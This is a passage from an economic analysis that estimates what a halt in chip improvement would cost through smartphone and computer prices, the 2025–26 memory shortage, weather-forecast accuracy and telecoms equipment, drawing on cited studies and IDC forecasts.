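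Greenwood and Kopecky chose the values of a, r and v that best matched American purchases. They calculated how much extra income people in 2004 would have needed to be as well off without computers. They got 2.1% of consumer spending, or 3.3% in a version of the model with more flexible tastes. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 0.03% for the minivan.

A rough formula gives nearly the same result:

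gain ≈ average share of spending × ln(old price ÷ new price)

Computers' share of spending rose from zero to 0.6%, an average of 0.3%, and 0.3% × ln(700) is about 2%. Another common shortcut, which assumes a straight-line demand curve, gives only 0.16%. But that line implies that nobody would have bought a computer at 55% above the 2004 price, and people had bought them at many times that price. I therefore find the larger figure more believable, although Greenwood and Kopecky give no margin of error and warn that their result depends on the mathematical form they chose for people's tastes.

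Smartphones improved almost as fast. Aizcorbe, Byrne and Sichel (2019), in *Getting Smart About Phones*, estimate that quality-adjusted mobile phone prices in the United States fell by 17% a year from 2010 to 2018. They used a hedonic index for smartphones and a matched-model index for older kinds of phone. Average prices stayed fairly flat, so most of the benefit came from better phones. By this measure, the same amount of money bought about 4.4 times as much phone in 2018 as in 2010.

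We can use the rough formula to estimate how much phone buyers would lose from a halt. The market-research firm IDC expects people to spend $650 billion on smartphones in 2027, which is about 0.6% of world GDP. Suppose better chips would have lowered quality-adjusted phone prices by 10% a year until 2040. Phones would then have become 4.4 times cheaper, and the loss would be 0.6% × ln(4.4), or 0.9% of world GDP. Much of this loss is already counted in lost output, because the official price index for phones in the US GDP accounts fell nearly as fast as the one Aizcorbe and colleagues built.

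That loss comes to about $960 billion a year, more than people spend on phones. This estimate is right only if buyers in 2040 would value further improvements as highly as the formula assumes, and many people who already own a good phone might not.

### Paying people to give up search and email

Another way to measure surplus is to ask people how much money they would accept to go without something. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers did this for online services in a study that MIT Sloan summarized. They offered people a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for a year in return for a stated sum, and varied the sum to find the amount at which half of users would accept.

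In 2017 the median amount people would need to be paid to give up search engines was $17,530, compared with $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. The medians for the other services ranged from $1,173 for video to $155 for messaging (Wladawsky-Berger, 2019). The researchers thought that search, email and maps ranked highest because they had few substitutes, according to Geography Realm's *How Much Would You Need to be Paid to Give Up Digital*.

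These amounts are hard to take literally. The eight medians add up to more than $32,000 a year, as much as many Americans earn. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the search figure hard to believe. Most of the choices were hypothetical, and a person who names a price for giving something up doesn't have to stay within a budget. The median for Facebook, $40 to $50 a month, is more credible because some participants really did have to stop using it.

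Even perfect answers would not measure the loss from a halt, because search engines and email would keep running on existing chips. The loss would be the extra value that better chips would have added to such services. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to measuring this in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, because they asked the same question twice about a quickly improving technology. The average amount that US adults would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026.

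The number of adult users also grew, from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplying users by the average gives a yearly value of about $115 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. But the median was $11.40 a month in 2026, so a minority who valued chatbots very highly account for most of the total. The study also does not separate the effect of better chips from the effects of better software or of people finding more uses for chatbots.

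### The memory shortage of 2025–26

AI data centres need the same DRAM and flash as phones and PCs. They also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, stacked memory that sits beside AI chips. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) attributes the memory shortage to this demand. The three biggest memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, earn more from HBM and other data-centre memory than from ordinary memory, so they gave it factory space, silicon wafers and money that could have gone to memory for phones and laptops.

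IDC expected DRAM output to rise by 16% and flash output by 17% in 2026, but this was slower growth than usual, and demand rose faster. By October, memory costs had risen about 350% from a year earlier, to 4.5 times their old level, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

In late 2025, memory accounted for 15–20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone. If only memory has changed in price since then, a set of parts that cost $100 now costs $153 to $170. Some manufacturers raised their prices, and others put in less memory. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) gives the example of a phone with 12 GB of working memory and 256 GB of storage, whose successor might have 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price. That would be an increase in the quality-adjusted price.

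Neither response works well for very cheap phones, which earn their makers almost nothing and have little memory to remove. Companies sold 173 million phones for less than $100 in 2025. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that sales of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. In February, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) had already called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical".

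The table shows IDC's December 2026 forecasts, as reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Some figures are calculated from the growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | not given | 180 million |
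| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Part of the 50% rise in the average phone price over two years comes from cheap models disappearing, so not everyone will pay 50% more. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that losing cheap models raises the average even if no other phone changes price. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average in both years, the average price of all other phones rises from about $690 to $810, or 17%. This probably understates the rise for a given model, because some phones that used to cost $180 now cost more than $200 and pull down the average of the more expensive group. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%.

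Sales of phones under $200 fall by 353 million between 2025 and 2027. This is more than the fall in the whole market, because sales of phones above $200 rise slightly.

IDC expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027, and its analysts Ubrani and Reith (2026) expect manufacturers to consider weaker machines to keep some models affordable.

IDC's forecasting record in this shortage is a reason to treat the 2027 figures as rough. In its pessimistic scenario from December 2025, phone sales would fall by 5.2% in 2026 and average prices would rise by 6–8%. It now expects sales to fall by 14% and prices to rise by 28.7% in 2026.

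### How far the shortage resembles a halt

If chips would otherwise have become 10% cheaper each year, a halt would leave them about 4.4 times as expensive after fourteen years as they would have been without it. Memory costs rose by about that much in a single year of the shortage. But the shortage raised prices suddenly, while a halt would only stop them from falling, so people could still afford the phones they could afford before. The 17% price rise for phones above $200 matches the effect of about a year and a half of a halt, if better chips would otherwise have made phones 10% cheaper each year.

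Companies can end a shortage by building factories, and no number of factories would end a halt. They may not end this shortage quickly, though. IDC (2026) blames it partly on memory makers that are deliberately limiting supply to protect their profits. New capacity will probably go to AI data centres first, and Gangwar reports that IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. (What an AI-chip freeze would do to memory supply is a separate question, because demand for HBM depends on how many AI chips companies buy as well as how good they are.)

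A halt that began now would also start when prices are unusually high. Phones could get cheaper for several years as factories caught up with demand, and people might conclude that the halt had cost them nothing, even though phones would be more expensive than if progress had continued.

### Who would lose most

People who don't yet own a smartphone have the most to gain from falling prices. More than 360 million phones sold for under $150 in 2025, and according to IDC, phones in that range make up nearly 60% of sales in Africa and 30% in India. IDC's (2026) May forecasts show the effect of losing these cheap phones, with sales expected to fall in 2026 by 23% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of phones sold early that year cost more than $800.

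The model that Greenwood and Kopecky built for computers shows why the order matters. The highest price at which someone will buy any computing rises with income, so as prices fall, the rich buy first and the poor follow. With the values they estimated, a household with a tenth of another's income starts buying when the price has fallen by a further half or so. That takes about three years if prices fall by 25% a year, and about seven if they fall by 10%. If prices stop falling, the poorer household has to wait until its income grows. (The model lets people buy a tiny fraction of a computer. Real households have to save up for a whole one, so the true delays are longer.)

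Consider a family that can spend $50 on a phone when the cheapest useful one costs $100. If its budget grows by 3% a year and the price falls by 10% a year, it can buy a phone after about five years. If the price stays at $100, it has to wait 23 years. This exaggerates the difference, because a phone needs a screen, a battery and assembly as well as chips, which would keep its price from falling by 10% a year forever. But even a much slower fall would bring the purchase forward by years.

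Used phones would soften the loss. Today a five-year-old phone is worse than a new one and may run new apps poorly. A few years into a halt, old and new phones would have the same chips, and programmers would have no faster phones to write for. But fewer used phones would reach poor countries if people in rich countries kept their phones until they broke.

Owners of good phones would lose less than the price indexes suggest if recent upgrades are worth little to them. Someone who buys a $1,200 phone every three years spends $400 a year. With nothing better on sale, they might keep each phone for five years and spend $240 a year, saving $160. If the better phones would have been worth $200 a year more to them, the halt would cost them only $40 a year.

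IDC reports that many buyers responded to higher prices in 2026 by keeping their phones longer, which suggests that they could do without a new one for a while. IDC also says that PCs with special processors for AI have so far failed to deliver what their makers promised.

iPhone sales point the other way. In August, Popal and colleagues expected them to fall by only 1.3% in 2026, so most people who were planning to buy an expensive phone seem to have gone ahead. That may not mean they cared about the improvements. Some needed to replace a broken phone or a worn-out one, and interest-free instalments hide part of the price.

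A better objection is that small improvements add up. An owner might pay almost nothing to move from a 2025 phone to a 2026 one, yet demand a great deal of money to go back to the iPhone 5, one of the best phones available in 2012. The surveys of online services don't settle this, because they covered losing a service completely, not using an older device. I expect these owners would lose very little from a short halt and much more from a long one, mainly the apps and uses that nobody would develop.

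The split of the total between rich and poor also depends on how gains are measured. Consumer surplus measures them by what people are able to pay. If a halt deprives a rich buyer of an improvement worth $600 in surplus and a poor buyer of a first phone worth $50 in surplus, the rich buyer's loss counts twelve times as much. But $50 could be several weeks' income for the poor buyer, who would also go without a phone.

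## Weather forecasting and other scientific computing

Scientists often need ten times as much computing power for each further step of progress. At the US weather agency, for example, three-day temperature forecasts became about a third of a degree Fahrenheit more accurate with each tenfold increase. A halt would make such increases much more expensive. Better methods could make up part of the loss. For example, since 2025, Europe's main forecasting centre has run machine-learning models that beat its older models on many measures and use about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

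### What computing power has bought in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with results in five fields. It measured computers by how much calculation they could do, while most earlier studies measured them by cost.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
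|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating, a measure of playing strength | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Average temperature error, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30–0.36°F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real shape, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that were not dry | 43 percentage points | 85% |

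A chess program rated 242 points higher than its rival would score about 80% against it. The measure of computing power depended on the records available. For chess it was the number of positions a program examined each second, and for weather it was the computer capacity of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency.

The last column shows how closely performance followed computing power, not how much of the improvement computing power caused. NOAA's satellites improved over the same decades as its computers and forecasts, and this method counts gains from anything that improved steadily alongside computers as gains from computing power. The percentages also include gains from new algorithms written to use the extra power. Thompson and colleagues defend the causal interpretation by pointing to experiments. NOAA can test the value of a computer twice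 as fast by letting its current one run for twice as long as a real forecast would allow.

A stricter test is whether performance jumped at the same time as computing power. For three-day weather forecasts, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power then shrinks to 0.21°F, and computing power explains 37% of the variation instead of 94%. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect is no longer statistically significant. In chess, computing power explains only 3% of the variation. This test is probably too strict, because programmers need time to make use of a new machine. Still, the economist Jeffrey Shrader, in Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), ranks better observations ahead of models and supercomputers as a cause of better forecasts.

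The evidence on proteins and oil is weaker. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could work out the computing power for only five models. When the developers of Rosetta@home ran the same software with ten times the computing power, its results on the hardest proteins improved by only about 3%, so much of the 6.7 points in the table probably came from better methods.

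BP's computers for oil exploration became about 200,000 times as powerful between 1999 and 2020. Thompson and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, which would add up to an impossible 228 points. They also estimate that increasingly difficult drilling lowered the rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period. Because these two large effects nearly cancel out, a small error in either estimate changes the result a lot, so the 43-point estimate deserves little weight.

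### Why each step costs ten times as much

All five results have the same form:

performance = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(computing power)

The logarithm rises by 1 whenever computing power is multiplied by 10, and b is the gain from each such step. Computing power therefore has to grow exponentially to produce steady improvement. In chess, for example, if each player has 10 possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 sequences, and one that looks six moves ahead has to consider a million, which is 100 times as many.

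NOAA's computing power grew by about 50% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase, its three-day error should have fallen by about 2.7°F between 1972 and 2017. It fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. (The close match isn't independent evidence, because Thompson and colleagues fitted the formula to these data.)

Suppose a weather service spends $50 million a year on computing, an invented figure. The table shows what further gains would cost during a halt, and how long the service would have to wait without a halt to get them for the same $50 million. The two rates are the earlier central guess for ordinary processors and the rule of thumb for AI chips, which many supercomputers now use.

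| Further cut in three-day error | Computing power needed | Yearly cost during a halt | Wait if computing gets 10% cheaper a year | Wait if it gets 30% cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33°F | 10 times | $500 million | 22 years | 6 years |
| 0.67°F | 100 times | $5 billion | 44 years | 13 years |
| 1°F | 1,000 times | $50 billion | 66 years | 19 years |

A halt would make forecasts less accurate than they would otherwise become, because a weather service on a normal budget can double its computing power several times only if hardware gets cheaper. The loss would be limited, since even many times more computing power improves forecasts only modestly. With a fixed budget, a halt lasting until 2040 would leave the three-day temperature error 0.2°F higher than on the baseline path at the slower rate of hardware improvement, and 0.7°F higher at the faster rate. The service could recover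 0.1°F by doubling its computing budget, and would have to double it again to recover the next 0.1°F.

### When it pays to wait for a faster computer

Some calculations take so long that scientists would finish sooner by waiting for better hardware. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out the best time to start. They assumed that a scientist can buy only one computer and that the speed available for a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's machine and the scientist waits s months before buying, then:

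months until finished = s + N × 2<sup>−s ÷ 18</sup>

The total time, including the wait, is shortest when the scientist waits s = 26 × ln(N ÷ 26) months before buying a machine, where N is the number of months the calculation would take on today's machine. For a ten-year calculation, N is 120 and the best wait is about 40 months, or 3.3 years. The new machine is 4.6 times as fast and needs 26 months, so the scientist finishes after about 5.5 years. After a halt, the machine on sale in 3.3 years would be no faster, and the calculation would take the full ten years.

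The 18-month doubling is a historical rate, and the result is very different at current rates. If computing gets 10% cheaper each year, the rate for ordinary processors, the scientist should wait six months and will save about five days. If it gets 30% cheaper, the rate for AI chips, the scientist should wait 3.6 years and will finish 6.4 years from now. A halt would therefore delay this calculation by 4.5 years at the old rate, 3.6 years at the AI-chip rate and less than a week at the rate for ordinary processors.

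### From finer grids to lives saved

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air in each one affects its neighbours. Smaller boxes can represent mountains and storms better, but halving every side makes eight times as many boxes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts shrank its boxes from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Many forecasters would like to reach 1 km with a more detailed atmosphere, and Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. On a fixed budget, getting there would take about 80 years if computing power per dollar grew 10% a year, or about 29 years at 30%.

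Forecasters also run an ensemble, which repeats the forecast with slightly different starting conditions to show how uncertain it is. This can multiply the computing needed by 50 to 100.

Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the United States. But that is the value of having forecasts at all, and a halt would take away only future improvements. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, come closer to measuring the value of better forecasts. They combined US death records for 2005–17 with next-day temperature forecasts and found that more people die when a forecast is milder than the actual weather. For instance, someone who expects a pleasant day may go out to garden and be caught in dangerous heat. Forecasts that are too extreme don't save lives to offset these deaths.

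Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving forecast errors would save 2,200 lives a year. They put the net value at $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of the value of the lives saved, because people also bear the cost of acting on forecasts.

The 0.2°F to 0.7°F of improvement lost by 2040 is 7% to 24% of NOAA's three-day error. If next-day errors would have fallen by the same percentages and the benefits are proportional, a rough estimate is that a halt would cause 300 to 1,050 additional American deaths a year by 2040, a net loss valued at $0.3 billion to $1 billion. The stricter estimate of computing power's effect would lower all of these numbers by about a third. The dollar loss is far smaller than the $1.3 trillion a year of lost output in the middle case after ten years, but GDP doesn't include deaths, so this loss would be in addition to it.

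More recent work suggests that the stakes will grow as the climate warms. Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, report that next-day temperature forecasts became 34% more accurate between 2005 and 2023. The median forecaster they surveyed expects errors to halve by 2100, which would reduce deaths on hot days by 18%, but only 11 of the 48 forecasters gave usable numbers. The forecasters most often mentioned data problems as something that could make forecasts worse. A halt would affect data much less than supercomputers.

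Hurricanes may matter more financially. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. When forecasters underestimated the wind speed in a county by 10 metres per second, damage there was $220 million higher than with a perfect forecast. They estimate that better forecasts since 2007 have cut the total cost per hurricane by 19%, or about $2 billion.

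It is hard to say how much of that came from computers. Wind-speed forecast errors fell from 13–20 mph before a national improvement programme to about 10 mph in 2013, but NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* reports that they have since stayed between 9 and 13 mph. NOAA's computing power grew for at least part of that time, so more computing power was evidently not enough to keep reducing the errors.

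### Whether better methods can replace better hardware

Better methods have made up for slower hardware before. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary PC from 1994 could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later.

Machine-learning weather models are a more important example. They learn from past weather how conditions change over the next six hours, then repeat that step to forecast several days, whereas physics-based models solve equations for the atmosphere. Chantry (2026) dates the first prototype of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) to early 2023. ECMWF put it into daily use in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS performs up to 20% better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones,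 and uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. An ensemble version followed in July.

If NOAA's three-day error fell by the full 20%, it would shrink by 0.6°F, nearly as much as the highest estimate of the accuracy lost to a halt until 2040. However, these models already exist, so their benefits belong in the baseline. They show how much a new method can achieve, but researchers can't count on finding another one just because chips have stopped improving.

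The energy saving also overstates what the method alone achieved. ECMWF reports that the AIFS ensemble has a resolution of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based one. If halving the sides of the grid cells takes eight times the computing, a physics-based model at 31 km would need about 40 times less than one at 9 km, so coarser resolution could account for much of the saving. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) includes the energy used for training and still finds that machine-learning models need 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model over a year of use, though this conclusion applies to low-resolution forecasts.

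Machine-learning models may also be weakest at forecasting extreme weather, where forecasts are worth most. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* quotes a researcher who calls the finding in its title a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Better forecasts of a cyclone's track help people decide whether to evacuate, but the savings that Molina and Rudik measured came from better forecasts of wind speed.

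#### What the new models still need

Most machine-learning weather models depend on physics-based models for their training data and starting conditions, as Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan explain in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*. Machine-learning models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Producing ERA5 used 15 billion of ECMWF's billing units, about as many as 83,000 physics-based forecasts would use, according to Chantry (2025) in *AI for the Earth System*.

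ECMWF is now computing a successor, ERA6, with a resolution of 14 km instead of 31 km, which takes about 11 times as much computing by the same eightfold rule. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) says the first part should come out towards the end of 2027. A halt wouldn't stop this work, because it runs on existing machines, but a similar improvement after ERA6 would need about ten times the computing power again.

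This dependence may weaken. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns directly from observations and needs neither ERA5 nor starting conditions from a physics-based model. It already produces forecasts every day, at resolutions of about 100 km and 30 km, but uses only some of the available observations. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announces that ECMWF is also testing machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead. If the prototype comes to match the existing system, a halt would do much less damage to everyday forecasting. Researchers would still want physics-based models to study conditions with no close match in the historical record, such as a much warmer climate.

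### Buying more machines of the same design

Under a halt, researchers could still gain computing power by buying more computers, as they have often done. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 7,500 times as much computing power as IBM's chess machine had used two decades earlier. Its chips were about 100 times better, and it had about 75 times as many processors. If chips had stopped improving after the chess machine was built, researchers could still have gained about 75 times as much computing power by adding processors.

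More machines help most when the work splits easily. An ensemble is ideal, because each computer can run a separate forecast. Protein researchers have spread their work across 100,000 processors in volunteers' computers around the world. A single high-resolution forecast is harder to spread across machines, because neighbouring grid boxes have to exchange results at every step and the forecast has to be ready on time. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work can't be split, adding machines can't make it more than 100 times as fast.

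Money would usually be the first limit on computing power, unless electricity was. In the invented example, the first tenfold increase in computing power costs the weather service an extra $450 million a year and reduces its three-day error by 11%. By the estimate in *Fatal Errors*, the same percentage improvement in next-day forecasts would be worth about $470 million a year in the United States, so if next-day forecasts improved that much, the increase would roughly pay for itself even without counting storms or farming. The next tenfold increase would cost another $4.5 billion a year for a similar benefit.

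Countries can afford more computing by sharing it. ECMWF works for 35 countries, and Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues (2026), in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services*, report that it gives them direct use of a quarter of its supercomputing resources. But governments worldwide spend only a little over $15 billion a year on weather forecasting, according to a figure that Shrader and colleagues cite, while the third tenfold increase in the example would bring one service's computing bill to $50 billion.

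## Telecommunications networks

A phone company could respond to a halt by buying more of the same machines. If traffic kept growing by 20% a year, a network that was already full would need about six times as much equipment after ten years. The cost to the public is harder to estimate because economists disagree about how to measure the price of the service. Estimates of the fall in British telecoms prices between 2010 and 2017 range from 37% to 96%, depending on whether the product is defined as calls, texts and internet access or simply as data.

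### Where the chips are

When someone watches a video on a phone, the data passes through chips at every stage. Routers, which are computers that direct traffic, pass it from the video company's servers towards the viewer. Optical equipment at each end of a fibre turns electrical signals into light and back. A base station, the radio equipment on a mast or roof, sends the data through the air, and the phone recovers it from a faint, noisy signal.

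Faster chips let a router handle more traffic. They also allow better signal processing in fibre and radio links, meaning the calculations that pack data into a signal and recover it at the other end. A transmitter that can send 16 distinct signals conveys 4 bits with each one, and with 256 it conveys 8. But the 256 signals are more alike, so noise makes the receiver confuse them more often. Transmitters therefore add extra bits that let the receiver find and correct errors. The receiver has to identify signals and correct errors millions of times a second, and in a phone it has to do so without draining the battery.

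These gains have a ceiling, which the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1948:

maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Bandwidth is the width of the range of frequencies in use. A channel 20 megahertz wide, with a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, can carry at most 133 million bits a second. Doubling the bandwidth doubles that limit, while doubling the signal power raises it by only 15%. No chip can exceed the limit, and the best error-correcting codes already come close to it. To carry more data, engineers put several antennas at each end of the link, which can carry separate streams on the same frequencies. Separating the streams takes still more calculation.

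Satellites give an unusually clear example of how signal processing can raise a network's capacity. Byrne and Corrado (2015), in *Prices for Communications Equipment*, list the capacity of each generation of satellites launched by the operator Intelsat. The model of the late 1980s had 69 transponders, each handling a fixed slice of bandwidth, and carried 15,000 phone circuits. Its successor, first launched in 1989, had 77 transponders and carried 120,000 circuits. Although bandwidth rose by only 12%, capacity rose eightfold, mostly because new equipment compressed speech and used the pauses in one call to carry speech from others.

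### Ten years without better equipment

Suppose a network has 1,000 identical units of equipment, all full. The number it needs later is:

units needed = 1,000 × growth in traffic ÷ growth in capacity per unit

At 20% a year, traffic grows 6.2-fold in ten years. If the capacity of each unit grew at the same rate, the company would still need 1,000 units, but under a halt it needs about 6,200. If capacity per unit would have grown by only 10% a year, the company would have needed about 2,400 units without the halt, so the halt multiplies its equipment by 2.6. That ratio depends only on the improvement that the halt prevents, but the number of extra units also depends on traffic growth.

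A company can add routing capacity by running extra routers side by side. Adding radio capacity is harder, because a second base station on the same mast, using the same frequencies, would mostly interfere with the first. The company has to build new sites and shrink the area each one serves, so that more sites can reuse the same frequencies. With 6.2 times as many sites in a city, base stations that were 500 metres apart would be about 200 metres apart.

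Real networks have spare capacity, but not where demand is highest. Ericsson's *Mobile traffic growth outlook* (2026) reports that demand in dense city locations can be up to 1,000 times demand in rural areas, and warns against using a region's average growth to predict local peaks. If traffic grew 20% a year, a rural mast using 5% of its capacity would take 16 years to fill up, while a mast at a busy railway station, already at 80%, would take just over one year. As with computers, replacing old equipment with the best existing models would delay some of the building.

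### How fast equipment prices fall

Byrne and Corrado found a problem with network equipment prices similar to the one in the dispute over processor prices. They estimate that the quality-adjusted price of communications equipment made in the United States fell by 9.8% a year from 1985 to 2009, while the official producer price index fell by 0.2% a year.

Official statisticians were late to cover some of the fastest-improving equipment, and had no producer price index for cellular systems until 2002. They also missed improvements in quality, much as the official processor index had. Byrne and Corrado used consultancies' sales figures to track narrow categories of equipment, and for satellites, whose prices are usually secret, they divided revenue by capacity. Narrow categories matter even for ordinary home telephones, where a price index that tracked 14 varieties from 1998 to 2006 fell by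 17% a year, about twice as fast as one that only separated corded phones from cordless ones.

Chips explain only part of the 9.8%. Manufacturers also moved production to cheaper countries, and lasers and other optical parts improved. Doms (2002), in *Communications Equipment*, points out that some performance gains of the 1990s were faster than Moore's law, which suggests that better transistors were not the only cause. Price per unit of capacity can also exaggerate the benefit to a buyer who leaves much of the capacity idle.

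Prices kept falling after 2009. The table shows average yearly changes calculated from the Federal Reserve's *Quality-Adjusted Price Indexes for Communications Equipment* (2018), which builds on the same research.

| Average yearly change in price | 2000–10 | 2010–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile base stations | −16.2% | −13.8% |
| Routers and other data networking | −14.1% | −15.5% |
| Long-distance fibre equipment | −17.4% | −20.3% |
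| All telecoms equipment | −12.5% | −10.5% |

The last row also includes slower-moving products, such as office phone systems.

Official figures have moved towards these estimates. In *Recent Trends in Communications Equipment Prices*, Byrne and Corrado (2015) compared their estimate that prices fell 13.4% a year in 2010–14 with a fall of 2.5% a year in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's index of what businesses pay. Part of the gap arose because the bureau's index includes navigation and medical instruments and leaves out phones that households buy. The bureau's current, revised series, *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*, shows a fall of 7.2% a year for the same period. If even that is too slow, communications equipment's contribution in the growth accounts, 0.10 percentage points a year, is too low.

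The same series fell by 5.7% a year from 2016 to 2021, then barely changed until 2024. Equipment still got cheaper relative to other goods over those last three years, because general prices rose quickly. The flattening may also reflect poorer data, since the Federal Reserve's detailed annual indexes stop at 2016. The cost of a halt is therefore very uncertain. If base stations would otherwise have kept getting cheaper at their 2010–16 rate, a unit of radio capacity would cost 4.4 times as much after a ten-year halt as it would have without one. At the official 2016–21 rate, it would cost 1.8 times as much. If prices have really stopped falling, a halt would make little difference.

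### The British dispute over what a phone company sells

Customers buy calls, texts and internet access, whose prices can move very differently from the price of a router. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* shows that the price index for household communication services fell by only about 2% in total from 2020 to 2024. Taken at face value, this small decline implies that households would have lost almost nothing from a halt.

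In Britain, data use grew 24-fold between 2010 and 2017, yet the telecoms industry's measured real value added fell by 8% between 2010 and 2016. The cause was the deflator, the price index that statisticians use to turn revenue into real output. It rose by 3% between 2010 and 2017, and the part covering sales to businesses left out broadband and mobile data.

*A Comparison of Deflators for Telecommunications Services Output* (Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues, 2020) calculates two replacement price indices. The first weights the average price of each service, such as a minute of calls or a unit of mobile data, by revenue, and it fell by 37%. The second treats data as the only product. It converts each minute of calls into 480 kilobytes and each text into 140 bytes, adds them to all other data, and divides the industry's revenue by the total. Revenue fell by 6% while data grew 24-fold, so the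 price of a unit of data fell by about 96% (0.94 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.04).

The two indexes differ so much because data made up 99.8% of the volume in 2017 but only about 40% of the revenue. When people switch from texts to WhatsApp, the data index falls sharply. The service index can even rise, because it treats texts and WhatsApp messages as unrelated products.

Engineers have a good argument for counting data. A network handles a WhatsApp call and an ordinary phone call in much the same way, and people may pay more for the ordinary call out of habit or because it comes in a bundle. But the data index counts a film that uses one gigabyte as equal to 35 hours of phone calls or seven million texts, and hardly anyone values them that way. Abdirahman and colleagues regarded the two indexes as upper and lower bounds on the true figure, and thought it too early to adopt the data index. They expected the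 gap to narrow if data kept growing as a share of revenue, although fixed charges for phone lines work against this.

The choice greatly changes the apparent cost of a halt. The table assumes a country spends 2% of GDP on telecoms and applies the earlier rough formula, share of spending × ln(old price ÷ new price), to seven years of price changes.

| Price index | Change, 2010–17 | Value of the price fall |
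|---|---|---|
| Official index at the time | +3% | none |
| Separate services, weighted by revenue | −37% | 0.9% of GDP |
| Data as the only product | −96% | 6.4% of GDP |

A halt would take away only the part of this progress that depends on better chips. The last figure is still hard to believe, since it would make seven years of progress in telecoms alone worth more than the middle estimate of the US economy's total loss over ten years of a halt. The service index seems a much better guide to what customers would lose, although it probably misses some of the value of new services. Abdirahman and colleagues also cite a study of US broadband which found that speed-adjusted prices fell by only 3–10% in total from 2004 to 2009.

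British statisticians have since adopted one of the options from this research in the national accounts, which added about 0.2 percentage points a year to GDP growth, according to ESCoE's *Enhancing UK telecoms price statistics* (2026). If telecoms make up about 2% of the economy, this implies that telecoms prices fell roughly 10 points a year faster than the old index showed. The service index fell about 7 points a year faster than the old index and the data index about 37, so the new official figures appear to be much closer to the service index.

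### Whether demand is still growing fast enough

Growth in global mobile traffic has slowed sharply but remains high. ComCom's *Mobile data traffic* (2025), the Swiss regulator's summary of Ericsson data, shows it falling from nearly 100% a year in 2018 to 20–25% in 2024. Telecompaper's *Global mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3* (2026) gives the latest figure, 229 exabytes a month (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). That is about 41 exabytes a month more than a year earlier, and the increase alone exceeds the world's total mobile traffic in mid-2019, which Ericsson's *Mobile traffic update* puts at just over 30 exabytes a month.

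| Yearly growth in traffic | Where the rate comes from | Identical equipment needed after ten years, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Ericsson's forecast of data per smartphone, 2025–31 | 3.1 times |
| 16% | Ericsson's forecast of all mobile traffic, 2026–32 | 4.4 times |
| 22% | Actual growth, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 7.3 times |
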